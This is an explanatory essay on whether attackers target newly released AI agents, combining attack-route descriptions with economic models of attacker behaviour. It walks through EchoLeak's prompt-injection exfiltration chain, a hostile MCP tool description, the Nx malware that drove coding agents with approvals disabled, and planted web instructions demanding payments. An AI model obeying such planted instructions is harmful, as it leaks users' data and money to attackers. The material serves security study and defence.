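# Attacks on deployed AI agents: whether and why they follow the release of new products

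## What a deployed AI agent is and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks by letting a language model choose tools and respond to what they return. Each tool is a function that the software can run, such as searching a mailbox, executing a command or making a payment. Companies now connect agents to email, code repositories and financial systems, and security researchers have shown repeatedly that an outsider can make an agent act against its user's interests. There is less evidence on whether criminals do this in practice and whether they target products soon after release, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an attack.

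### How an agent works

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition many engineers accept. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) breaks the loop into steps. After the agent receives a goal, the model reasons over its context (all the text it is currently given) and selects a tool and the arguments to pass to it. The surrounding software runs the tool, the model reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the model judges that the goal is met. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the same loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

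Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant when a supplier expects payment. The model requests a mailbox search, and the software adds the matching emails to the context, next to the employee's question. The model then answers or calls another tool based on this combined text, so whoever wrote the emails can influence what the agent does next.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* highlights that tool results return to the context and that the model chooses its tools while running, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Many agents also keep notes or summaries from one session to the next, so a single planted instruction can outlast the conversation in which it arrived.

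### What deployment changes

A deployed AI agent is one that real users or organisations rely on, with real data and accounts. Researchers can also attack test agents, which have invented mailboxes and test accounts, without harming anyone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used deployed agents. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the United States' civilian cybersecurity agency, and five other government bodies issued guidance on adopting agents. CISA described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments.

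The most obvious change is in access, meaning the data, accounts and actions that an agent's credentials open to it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists customer data, financial accounts and system controls. Coding agents have particularly broad access. According to Kaspersky's *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (2026), they can modify files, run commands and install packages, and developers often let them do so without confirming each action. Kaspersky, which sells security software, adds that misuse is hard to spot because a coding agent may open a file of passwords as part of its normal work, whereas a strange program opening the same file sets off an alarm.

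Deployment also exposes an agent to content that nobody has vetted. Deployed agents read web pages, incoming mail and shared documents. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) describes this environment as usually untrusted and often adversarial. Strangers can often get text to an agent without having an account on it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, takes questions only from an organisation's own staff, but anyone can email those staff. Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps, accepts reports without authentication because errors often happen to anonymous visitors, so an anonymous visitor can send text to any coding agent that reads the reports.

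*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that more than 10,000 businesses had integrated Copilot by mid-2024, so one flaw in the shared service could have exposed many organisations at once.

### Four routes of attack

An attacker can reach a deployed agent through the content it reads, the components it installs, the software around the model, or the credentials it holds.

Attacks through content rely on prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or operator's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the agent, for instance by typing into a company's public support assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in something the agent will later read, such as a web page, email or file, and a user unknowingly triggers the attack. Reddy and Gujral trace the idea to Perez and Ribeiro, who in 2022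 described attacks that replace the model's task and attacks that extract its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that concealed text on a web page could override a chatbot's rules.

Prompt injection exploits the way language models take in text. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that the operator's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document all reach the model as a single stream of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, with no reliable way to mark some as commands and others as data. That is one reason why practical, general-purpose defences "remain largely elusive", as *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim et al., 2026) puts it. The damage an injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the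 combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. If an agent has all three, one planted text can make it collect the private data and send it out.

The second route of attack is through components. Few organisations build every tool their agents use. Many tools come from other publishers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Idealogic's *What is an AI agent?*, Anthropic released MCP in late 2024 and handed it to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025. Other components are skills, which are add-on packages of instructions or code that extend what an agent can do. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker publishes a hostile component or tampers with a legitimate one, and the victim installs it, trusting that it is safe.

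A hostile component can run malicious code, like any other bad software package. It can also manipulate an agent through a tool's description, which the agent reads to learn when to call the tool and what data to supply. Kaspersky relays a scenario from Microsoft in which a finance agent checks suppliers' bank details through an outside MCP service. The service's owner quietly changes the description so that the agent also sends data on unpaid invoices. The employee sees a normal answer, and the company had authorised each individual step. Kaspersky could not tell from Microsoft's wording whether this had happened or was hypothetical.

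Attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws without persuading the model to do anything. An agent product contains login pages, network services, installers and a sandbox, which is meant to limit what the agent can access, and programmers make the usual mistakes in all of them. Help Net Security describes a flaw in MCP infrastructure that let an attacker run code remotely. Another flaw, in Codex, let the agent's own output redefine the limits of its sandbox. This flaw involves the model, but the mistake was in the code that enforced those limits.

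An attacker may also steal an agent's credentials. Agents hold API keys and OAuth tokens, strings of characters that other services accept in place of a password. A thief who copies one can use the connected account directly, without giving the model a malicious instruction. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) includes token theft and account takeover in its taxonomy of threats, separately from the compromise of components.

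Real incidents often combine these routes, and other classifications group attacks differently. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, sorts the ways an event can begin into eight families, including direct and indirect prompt injection, malicious components and conventional vulnerabilities. Stolen credentials have no family, although the registry's separate index of mechanisms has an entry for abuse of identity and privilege. The omission is defensible, since attackers often steal a key in one attack and use it to start the next.

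### EchoLeak, step by step

The best-documented example of indirect prompt injection against a widely used product is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security made public on 11 June 2025. To answer an employee's question, Copilot searches the material that employee can open, including email, stored files and Teams chats, and passes the relevant parts to the model. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account of the vulnerability that resulted from this design.

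The attacker began by emailing an employee of the target organisation, which required no account or position there. The email contained instructions for Copilot worded as if they were for the employee, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. The employee did not have to open the email.

Nothing more happened until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding and leave of absence as examples. Copilot's search then retrieved the attacker's email along with genuine internal material. The model followed the email's instructions, picking out sensitive information from its context and writing it into a web address in its answer.

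The data left the organisation when the program displaying the answer automatically tried to load the address, as it would load a picture. Microsoft had restricted such requests to a list of approved sites, but the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so the data reached the attacker's server through that service. In the planted instructions, the attacker also told Copilot not to mention the email, and Reddy and Gujral note that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

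Ravia describes the chain as prompt injection combined with traditional web vulnerabilities. Without the gaps in link filtering and in the approved list, the data would not have leaked even if the model had followed the email's instructions.

Press coverage called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The victim did not have to click on anything malicious, but did have to be using Copilot. Ravia, SecurityWeek and Kumar and colleagues all describe Copilot retrieving the email while handling a request from the user. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead reported that Copilot scans email in the background, which suggests that the victim could have been entirely passive.

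The idea was not entirely new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email led the assistant to gather data from the inbox and put it in a link. That version worked only if the user clicked the link. Willison (2025) counted a dozen products in which researchers had already found the same general type of attack.

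Aim reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers before the disclosure, so customers had nothing to install. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for such a repair, partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. Both companies had a commercial stake, since Microsoft sells Copilot and Aim was selling protection for agents. But their interests conflicted, and no later source documents a victim.

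### From vulnerability to realised harm

Reddy and Gujral present this episode as the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system, although their own timeline records no exploitation by attackers. Kumar and colleagues classify it as demonstrated rather than realised, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The latter classification is better, because although the flaw was in a real product, the only people known to have used it were the researchers who reported it.

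Four terms keep these stages apart.

| Term | Meaning | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that an attacker could use | Yes, in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Demonstration | A researcher's proof that an attack works, with no real victim | Yes, by Aim Security in January 2025 |
| Attack attempt | An attacker's real try against a real target, successful or not | None known |
| Realised harm | An actual loss to a real person or organisation | None documented |

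Severity scores describe what a flaw would allow, not how far it has moved up this ladder. The public record of this Copilot flaw, GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), lists scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The two bodies disagreed mainly over whether the attack crossed from one security domain into another. CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the same record three days after the disclosure.

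Kumar and colleagues' registry covers 487 events across the field. Of these, 285 became known through responsible disclosure or research demonstrations, and only 5 of them involved realised harm. Another 110 were attacks or attempts observed in the wild, and 92 of these did involve such harm. The remaining 92 events had no attacker. The registry depends on what people choose to publish, and failed attempts are rarely reported, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

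Evidence of attempted attacks is the easiest kind to misread. Researchers have found many public web pages that contain hidden instructions for AI systems, but Kaspersky points out that such a page does not prove that any agent obeyed it. Kaspersky says confirmed compromises by this method "remain scarce". Some harm may also go unrecorded, because the victim of an attack as hard to notice as EchoLeak would have little to report.

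A few cases fall between a laboratory proof and realised harm. Kaspersky describes researchers who planted false error reports in Sentry, which led coding agents at more than a hundred companies to install a package that contacted the researchers' server but took nothing. The companies had not agreed to the test, so it went further than a laboratory proof, but it remains a demonstration because it caused no loss. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, count as realised harm a research project that ran code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented.

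### Attacks on agents and attacks with agents

An attack on a deployed agent abuses an agent that the victim runs and the access the victim gave it. Much of the news about AI and crime instead concerns people who use AI systems to scout targets, search for vulnerabilities or write malware, and their victims may have no AI at all. Figures on one kind of attack are weak evidence about the other. For example, a rise in AI-written malware would not show that anyone had attacked an agent.

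In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a set of software packages for developers. According to Kaspersky, they stole a publishing token and released altered versions of several packages. Once installed, the malicious code checked whether the developer's machine already had a coding agent such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. If so, it started the agent with its approval prompts switched off and instructed it to search for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers used an agent as a tool, but the case still counts as an attack on a deployed agent because the agent and its access belonged to the victim. The agents sometimes refused the task, and the attackers had to rewrite their code to wait for the slow ones to finish.

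## The view that attackers follow users, money and access

The attackers who compromised Nx wanted passwords and cryptocurrency, and they looked for them on machines where developers had already installed coding agents. Many security researchers expect more attacks of this kind because an attack can make a profit once a product has enough users and those users have connected it to things worth stealing. Building an attack takes time and money, and attacking a product with few users rarely recovers the cost. On this view the launch date matters little, because attackers may arrive within weeks or only years later, depending on how quickly the product becomes popular.

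### When an attack pays

A simple model of the attacker's return has four parts:

return = users reached × success rate × value per victim − fixed cost of building the attack

The success rate is the share of the users reached who become victims. The value per victim is what the attacker earns from each one, which may differ from what the victim loses. The fixed cost covers finding a weakness and writing and testing the attack, and it stays the same however many people the attack reaches.

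Suppose an attacker spends $50,000 on an attack against an AI assistant. The attack works on 0.1% of users and earns $200 from each victim, an average of 20 cents per user reached, so the attacker breaks even at 250,000 users. If the maker then lets the assistant make payments and this raises earnings to $400 per victim, the attacker breaks even at 125,000 users, even though the assistant is no easier to attack.

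The same arithmetic explains why so many possible attacks never happen. Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, even though many ignore basic precautions. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley argue that someone who attacks many people must profit on average across everyone attacked, including those on whom the attack fails.

Their main example is a bank customer who uses her dog's name as her password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and an attacker can automatically discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. He then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they get into the same accounts and have to share the money. If each account holds $100, each attacker makes an average of one ten-thousandth of a cent per person he tries. The careless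 customer escapes because there are too few like her to make the attack profitable. An agent that obeys hidden instructions could escape in the same way if most other agents ignored them.

Florêncio and Herley add that an attack has to beat the attacker's other options. They cite a demonstrated attack on the chip-and-PIN system that protects European payment cards. Criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that lacked the protection. Breaking even is therefore not enough for a criminal who already earns a living from ordinary phishing. He will learn to attack agents only if the return is better than from phishing.

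The value per victim is also easy to overestimate. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley points out that banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. A mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of stolen passwords does. Herley also reports that criminals paid about $100 to $180 for a thousand infected computers in developed markets, or less than 20 cents each, which makes the $200 in the invented example look high.

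### Why malware writers ignored the Mac

Gruber (2008) observed that Apple's Mac had about 5% of the market but almost no malware. If attackers had divided their effort in proportion to users, the Mac should have had about 5% of the malware.

*When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) offers an explanation from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others do. It assumes that each malware writer picks whichever platform pays better. As long as Windows pays better for everyone, no one attacks the Mac, and the Mac's share of users makes no difference until that share reaches a threshold.

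The journalist Andy Greenberg set out the calculation in a 2012 Forbes article, which MacSurfer reproduces. O'Donnell assumed that every Windows user ran antivirus software that stopped 80% of new malware, that no Mac user ran any, and that all computers were equally valuable to an attacker. If *f* is the share of computers that are not Macs and *v* is the value of a successful attack, the two platforms pay equally well when

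(1 − 0.8) × *f* × *v* = (1 − *f*) × *v*

The value *v* cancels out and *f* comes to 5/6, so Macs become worth attacking when they make up one sixth of the market, or about 17%. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) shows how strongly market share can outweigh security in this model. If Macs had 4% of the market and stopped 80% of attacks, and Windows had 85% of the market, criminals would attack only Windows until it stopped more than 99% of attacks.

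Attacks came earlier than O'Donnell had calculated. In April 2012 a program called Flashback infected around 700,000 Macs, when Macs had about 11% of the market, according to ;login:'s *Musings* (2012). O'Donnell told Greenberg that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed, which made Windows less rewarding to attack and lowered the threshold for the Mac. Greenberg calculated a threshold of 6.5% using the 93% detection rate of the weakest product in a recent test. The best product detected 99.7%, which would put the threshold at 0.3%.

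The threshold can lie anywhere from less than 1% to 17%, so it does not predict much. Estimates of Apple's market share also varied. *OS X Mass Exploitation*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, put its worldwide share in 2011 at just over 5%, while Engadget (2011) reported 11.7% to 17.6% for the United States, Canada and several European countries. Flashback arrived early, late or on time depending on which figures are used. A columnist in SecurityBrief UK had already objected to the "invocation of game theory as justification for an arbitrary figure", and recalled that Macs had suffered significant threats in the 1990s.

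Other causes probably contributed. Securelist's timeline shows that Oracle fixed the flaw in its Java software on 15 February 2012, attackers were exploiting the flaw by 10 March, and Apple released its own fix only on 3 April. The delay raised the attackers' success rate regardless of the Mac's market share. Mac malware was also becoming easier to make. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* quotes a security researcher who said that criminals could buy ready-made malware for Windows but had to build their own tools for the Mac. A kit for making Mac malware had by then gone on sale, and O'Donnell said in Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious* that people were "testing the waters".

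Criminals turned to the Mac as it gained users and Windows became harder to attack, so Fortune's *Why are there no Mac viruses?* (2009) went too far in rejecting the market-share explanation altogether. Kaspersky counted practically no Mac malware in 2003 and about 250 instances in April 2012. Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem* reports that in 2021 Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, called the amount of Mac malware unacceptable, although he was then defending the iPhone's stricter controls in court. O'Donnell was right about the direction of change, but his model could not predict when it would happen.

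O'Donnell treated market share as fixed, whereas Arce's model allows users to leave a platform that attackers target. In Arce's model, a platform's market share settles in inverse proportion to the square root of its vulnerability, the chance that an attack on it succeeds. A platform with twice its rival's users must therefore be a quarter as vulnerable. Arce gives Windows 91% of the personal computer market and the Mac 7.5%, which by his formula would make Windows nearly 150 times less vulnerable than the Mac. That is hard to believe, so people evidently choose computers mostly for reasons other than security. If they choose AI agents the same way, a popular agent will keep its users and remain attractive to attackers even after attacks begin.

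### Macro viruses and Mirai

The history of macro viruses is better evidence that attackers follow users than that they follow money. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, and a macro virus copies itself from one document to the next. According to Virus Bulletin's *Throwback Thursday* (2015), a reprint of a 1999 article, the researcher Joel McNamara wrote the first real macro viruses for Microsoft Word and Excel in December 1994 as a demonstration. Concept, the first to spread among ordinary users, appeared in the summer of 1995 and soon became the most widespread virus ever.

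Infections then grew quickly, according to surveys by the security company ICSA. ESJ's *Viruses Breed Macro-Level Headaches for Companies* (1999) gives monthly rates of 10.25 infections per 1,000 computers in 1996, 21.45 in 1997 and 31.85 in 1998. These figures include every kind of virus, but Word and Excel viruses made up about 84% of the infections from the ten most common viruses in 1997–98. The rate reached 80 in 1999, an increase that Stanford University (2000) attributes to viruses that spread by email, including Melissa.

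Popularity alone was not enough. According to O'Reilly's *Macro Viruses*, antivirus experts had expected similar viruses in the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and the word processor WordPerfect, and were perplexed when these did not become common. Virus Bulletin explains that Lotus macros could open files only through the menus, so a user would have watched the infection happen on the screen. In the model's terms, the success rate was close to zero, and no number of users could make up for that. Most virus writers of the period were also hobbyists who earned nothing from their viruses but wanted them to spread, which Word made possible.

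Mirai was a different kind of attack because the attackers did not want the victims' data or money. It was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control, made up mainly of home routers, cameras and other cheap internet-connected equipment. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) followed it for seven months in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. According to the summary of their figures in eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, settled at 200,000 to 300,000, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November 2016 and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

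A hijacked camera was worth almost nothing alone, but hundreds of thousands of devices could send enough traffic to knock large websites offline. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that the hosting company OVH measured attacks of more than one terabit per second, the largest on public record at the time. Antonakakis and colleagues stress that the method of infection was simple. The attackers had low fixed costs, a high success rate and an enormous number of devices to choose from, so it was worth infecting devices of tiny value, including cameras whose owners thought nobody would bother to attack them.

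### How access changes the calculation for agents

An agent's access mainly affects how much an attacker can gain from each victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes hidden instructions that the security company Forcepoint found on public web pages. One set was written to make agents with payment access send $5,000 through PayPal. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani argues that the impact of such an instruction "scales with AI privilege", since a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is of little use to an attacker. There is no known victim of the PayPal attempt.

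Other attackers have asked for much less. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* covers research by the security company Zscaler into websites that tell agents to pay a few dollars in cryptocurrency for a fake software licence. Zscaler suspects the attackers chose small sums to stay within agents' spending limits. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models made the payment. The attackers' wallet had received some money, but never the amount the website requested, so there is no evidence that any real agent paid.

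At $5 per victim, the attacker in the invented example would need to reach 10 million users instead of 250,000. Such small payments make sense only if the attack is very cheap, very successful or very widespread. The real attack may well have been cheap, since SC Media reports that its code had the heavy commenting typical of AI-written programs.

Giving agents access to payments could also weaken Herley's point about money mules. An agent that can send cryptocurrency can make an irreversible payment directly to the attacker, who then doesn't need a mule to pass the money on. An agent that can only use an ordinary bank account helps the attacker less, because the bank can still stop or reverse the transfer.

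Agents may also make profitable victims easier to find. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to be profitable, he must find a visible feature about 500 times more common among the good targets than among the rest. For most attacks on individuals, there is no such feature. But an agent with access to a mailbox or hard disk can search it for valuable material after the attack has begun, as the Nx attackers instructed agents to do. The attacker can therefore send the same instruction to everyone and let the victims' agents do the sorting at the victims' expense.

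Access can make even a small group of users worth attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes targeted attacks, which require work on each victim, from attacks that take almost the same effort however many people they reach. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims whose value is both unusually high and visible from outside. An agent that pays invoices for companies could meet both conditions, especially if its maker publishes a list of customers.

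Suppose, in another invented example, that an attack on such an agent costs $50,000 to build, succeeds against 5% of companies and earns $100,000 from each success. The attacker then earns an average of $5,000 per company targeted and breaks even at 10 companies. The cost of researching each company would raise that number somewhat, but it would still be thousands of times smaller than the number of users that the attack on the consumer assistant needed. The number of users alone is therefore a poor guide to which agents will attract attackers.

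As with Mirai, some attackers who target AI services want the computing capacity and do not need the owner to have anything else worth stealing. Some companies and hobbyists run AI models on servers that anyone on the internet can reach, and each request costs the owner money. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes how the security company Symantec imitated one of these services in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot, a decoy system that records attacks. Attackers sent it the complete instructions for a hacking program that would use the victim's model to plan break-ins, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The honeypot recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were attempts to locate AI services, use stolen keys or find exposed configuration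 files. Many of the services the attackers looked for were bare models rather than agents, although they also targeted MCP servers.

### Prompt-injection tools for sale

Proofpoint, a company that sells email security, monitors closed criminal forums. Its *Notes from Underground* describes sellers there advertising tools for indirect prompt injection by subscription, from about $150 a month. Two trade press articles, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 30 July 2026) and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 13 August 2026), covered the research and reported that criminals were developing such tools.

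The tools produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages that contain instructions for an AI agent but look harmless to a person. The calendar version exploits programs that add invitations to a calendar before the recipient accepts them. An assistant that later summarises the meeting may read the attacker's text. Proofpoint also describes plans to put instructions inside online advertisements.

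These advertisements are good evidence that some criminals see a market, but weaker evidence that the tools work. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF samples. It has not seen criminals use hidden email instructions regularly or on a large scale. It also says that criminals have turned to AI systems less than many security leaders expected, and suggests that they have little incentive to change while deceiving people remains so effective. This explanation applies Florêncio and Herley's argument about better alternatives to agents.

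A rental market could lower the attacker's fixed cost. If the attacker in the first example could replace the whole $50,000 with one month's subscription at $150, the break-even point would fall from 250,000 users to 750. This is the most favourable case for the attacker. The buyer would still have to deliver the messages and turn any stolen data into money, and would earn nothing from an agent that ignored the instructions. Still, the Mac's history suggests that the sale of ready-made tools deserves attention, because the lack of them had helped to keep attacks on Macs rare.

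Discussion on underground forums is broader evidence of criminal interest, but it is harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) reports a study by the security company Bitsight of 16 such forums between February and August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%, while mentions of phishing fell by 8.5%. But people on these forums also discuss using agents to attack ordinary systems, so the increase doesn't show that more of them plan to attack agents. Bitsight also found forum members studying a campaign of about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. The criminals behind it used an established way of spreading malware and disguised some of it as components that agent users were looking for.

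Researchers from Google and Forcepoint found instructions for AI systems hidden on public websites but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Forcepoint did find the same templates on several sites and takes this as a sign of organised tools. That fits what Proofpoint saw for sale, although nobody has connected the two.

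### Forgotten products and interested witnesses

Word macros, Flashback and Mirai are famous because the attacks happened. Popular products that escaped attack leave little to write about, so a list of well-known cases will always seem to confirm that attackers follow users. WordPerfect and Lotus 1-2-3 are useful exceptions, remembered only because experts had expected attacks on them. A fair test would start with a list of products at launch, track how many users and how much access each gained, and record which ones attackers chose. Research on the honeymoon period, the time between a software release and its first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability, comes closer to this test because it follows products from release.

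The model's flexibility makes this problem worse. If attackers ignore a popular product, a defender of the view can say that the success rate was too low or that another target paid better. If they attack an obscure one, the defender can say that the victims must have been valuable. O'Donnell, to his credit, published a number in advance, but he could explain the miss only by changing an assumption afterwards. He also acknowledged that his model leaves out targeted attacks in which the attacker does not want money, such as the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. The model is most useful for ruling out attacks that lose money on average, since these are unlikely to become lasting criminal businesses. It is much less useful for predicting when attacks on a particular agent will begin.

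The other objection is that Proofpoint, Forcepoint, Zscaler, Symantec and Bitsight all sell security products or services, and customers have more reason to buy if they believe attackers are about to arrive. O'Donnell worked for security companies too. Herley notes that widely circulated estimates of cybercrime losses have relied on bad statistics and been wrong by orders of magnitude.

These companies' commercial interest is a reason to separate what they recorded from what they forecast, though it does not make their observations false. Proofpoint saw tools for sale and predicts that more criminals will target agents. Statements against a company's own interest, such as Zscaler's finding that no payment matched the sum requested, deserve more trust. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* also concedes that defenders know little more about how attackers target AI in practice than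 they did two years earlier, although the company sells protection for agents.

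## The view that new software is left alone at first

A new product with many users and valuable data can go months without being attacked, because attackers have to learn how it works and may already have other attacks that make money. Research on ordinary software supports both reasons. New programs often go some time before anyone publishes a serious flaw in them, and criminals keep using old attacks long after better ones become possible. If the same is true of AI agents, a company that adopts a new one has some time to secure it.

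### The honeymoon study

Software engineers usually expect a program to have the most bugs on the day it comes out. Users report the obvious bugs first, programmers fix them, and the remaining bugs are harder to find, so the rate of discovery falls. If security flaws followed the same pattern, people would find them fastest in the first weeks.

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues tested this expectation on 38 popular software packages, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server. They matched the release dates of 700 versions with more than 30,000 vulnerabilities that became public between January 1999 and January 2008. They counted only flaws that someone had shown could be exploited in practice.

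For each version, they compared the honeymoon period with the wait for the second vulnerability:

honeymoon ratio = days from release to first vulnerability ÷ days from first to second vulnerability

Suppose a program comes out on 1 March, its first vulnerability becomes public on 29 June and its second on 17 September. The waits are 120 and 80 days, so the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 means the second vulnerability took less time to appear than the first, contrary to what engineers expect. If the second had taken 160 days, the ratio would be 0.75, even though the program would still have gone its first four months without a public vulnerability.

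The ratio was above 1 for 431 of the 700 versions, or 62%. The median ratio was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases. Honeymoons lasted from one day to more than three years, with a median of 110 days.

The effect is smaller than it first appears, because 62% should be compared with 50%. If flaws came to light at random and at a steady rate, the first wait would be longer than the second about half the time. The share varied from 71% in 2002 to 49% in 2004. One flaw in shared code can end the honeymoon of several versions, so the 700 versions are not independent tests. The medians are 1.23 for open-source releases, 1.48 for closed-source releases and 1.54 for all releases, which are hard to reconcile because a combined median normally falls between those of its parts. Even so, the results contradict the idea that discovery is fastest just after release, which would put the share well below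 half.

### Familiarity and reused code

Clark and colleagues argue that new software is safer at first because attackers don't know it yet. Once someone has found one flaw, the next may be easier to find because it is similar or because the same tools can uncover it. News of the first flaw may also attract other attackers to a product that now looks weak. The study did not test which of these mechanisms matters most.

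Reused code provides the best evidence for the role of familiarity. Of the first flaws found in new versions, 77% also affected at least one earlier version, so they had gone unnoticed for at least one release. If these had simply been the easiest flaws to find, most should have been in the new code. The honeymoon ratio was also almost twice as high when the first flaw was in new code as when it was in old code, apparently because attackers made faster progress with code they had already had time to study.

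Some versions had no honeymoon because they came out with a flaw that was already public. On the day it officially went on sale, Windows 7 was vulnerable to several viruses written for Windows XP. When Clark and colleagues included such cases, the median honeymoon fell from 110 days to 83 and the median ratio from 1.54 to 1.0. The typical version then had no early advantage, so the main result depends on leaving these cases out.

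*Moving Targets*, a later study of Firefox by Clark, Collis and colleagues, tests the familiarity explanation more strictly. In June 2011 Mozilla began to release a new version of Firefox every six weeks, each adding an average of 290,000 lines of code. It also maintained a slower edition for organisations, which received little except security fixes. The study found 465 published vulnerabilities in the fast edition and 420 in the slow one. All but 45 of those in the fast edition were in code that the two editions shared. Only five of the 45 came from newly added code and became public while that version was current.

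Clark and colleagues conclude that frequent changes gave Firefox one honeymoon after another, because attackers had to keep relearning the program. Six weeks is a short time to find, report and publish a flaw, so slow disclosure may explain some of the difference. But the code of each version had been public for up to 18 weeks before release.

The honeymoon might instead be the time a product takes to gain users, which would support the view that attackers follow users and money. *Moving Targets* reports that Gopalakrishna and Spafford had suggested this explanation, and that Ozment objected that it assumes a fixed share of users are looking for flaws. The 2010 study did not measure user numbers, so it can't settle the question. But Firefox already had a huge number of users, so a lack of users cannot explain why so few flaws were published in its newest code.

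### The work-averse attacker

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, studied when attackers who already have a working exploit bother to build another. Many methods of managing security risk assume that an attacker will eventually use every flaw available. Allodi and colleagues assume instead that a new exploit has a high fixed cost and that an old one costs almost nothing to keep using. The old exploit loses value only as people repair their computers:

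computers still vulnerable after time *t* = *N* × *θ* × e^(−*λt*)

Here *N* is the number of potential targets, *θ* is the share that had the flaw at the start, and *λ* is the rate at which owners fix it.

In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, an earlier version of the research, Allodi and Massacci give a rule for when an attacker switches exploits. The attacker builds a new exploit when its expected income, minus the cost of building it, exceeds what the old one would still earn. Suppose each exploit earns $1 from every computer it works on, and the old one works on 100,000 computers. A new one would work on 120,000 but cost $50,000 to build, leaving $70,000. The attacker therefore keeps the old exploit until repairs leave fewer than 70,000 computers vulnerable to it.

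The 2021 version calculates the best time to introduce the new exploit:

*T\** = (1/*δ*) × log[*C*/*r* − (*δ*/(*λ* + *δ*)) × Δ*θ* × *N*]

*C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* is the revenue per computer, and Δ*θ* is the extra share of computers that the new exploit can compromise. The discount rate *δ* measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer when the new exploit costs more, and less time when each computer brings in more revenue or the new exploit reaches more computers that the old one missed. Researchers cannot observe a criminal's discount rate or income, so they can test the direction of these effects but not the exact delay.

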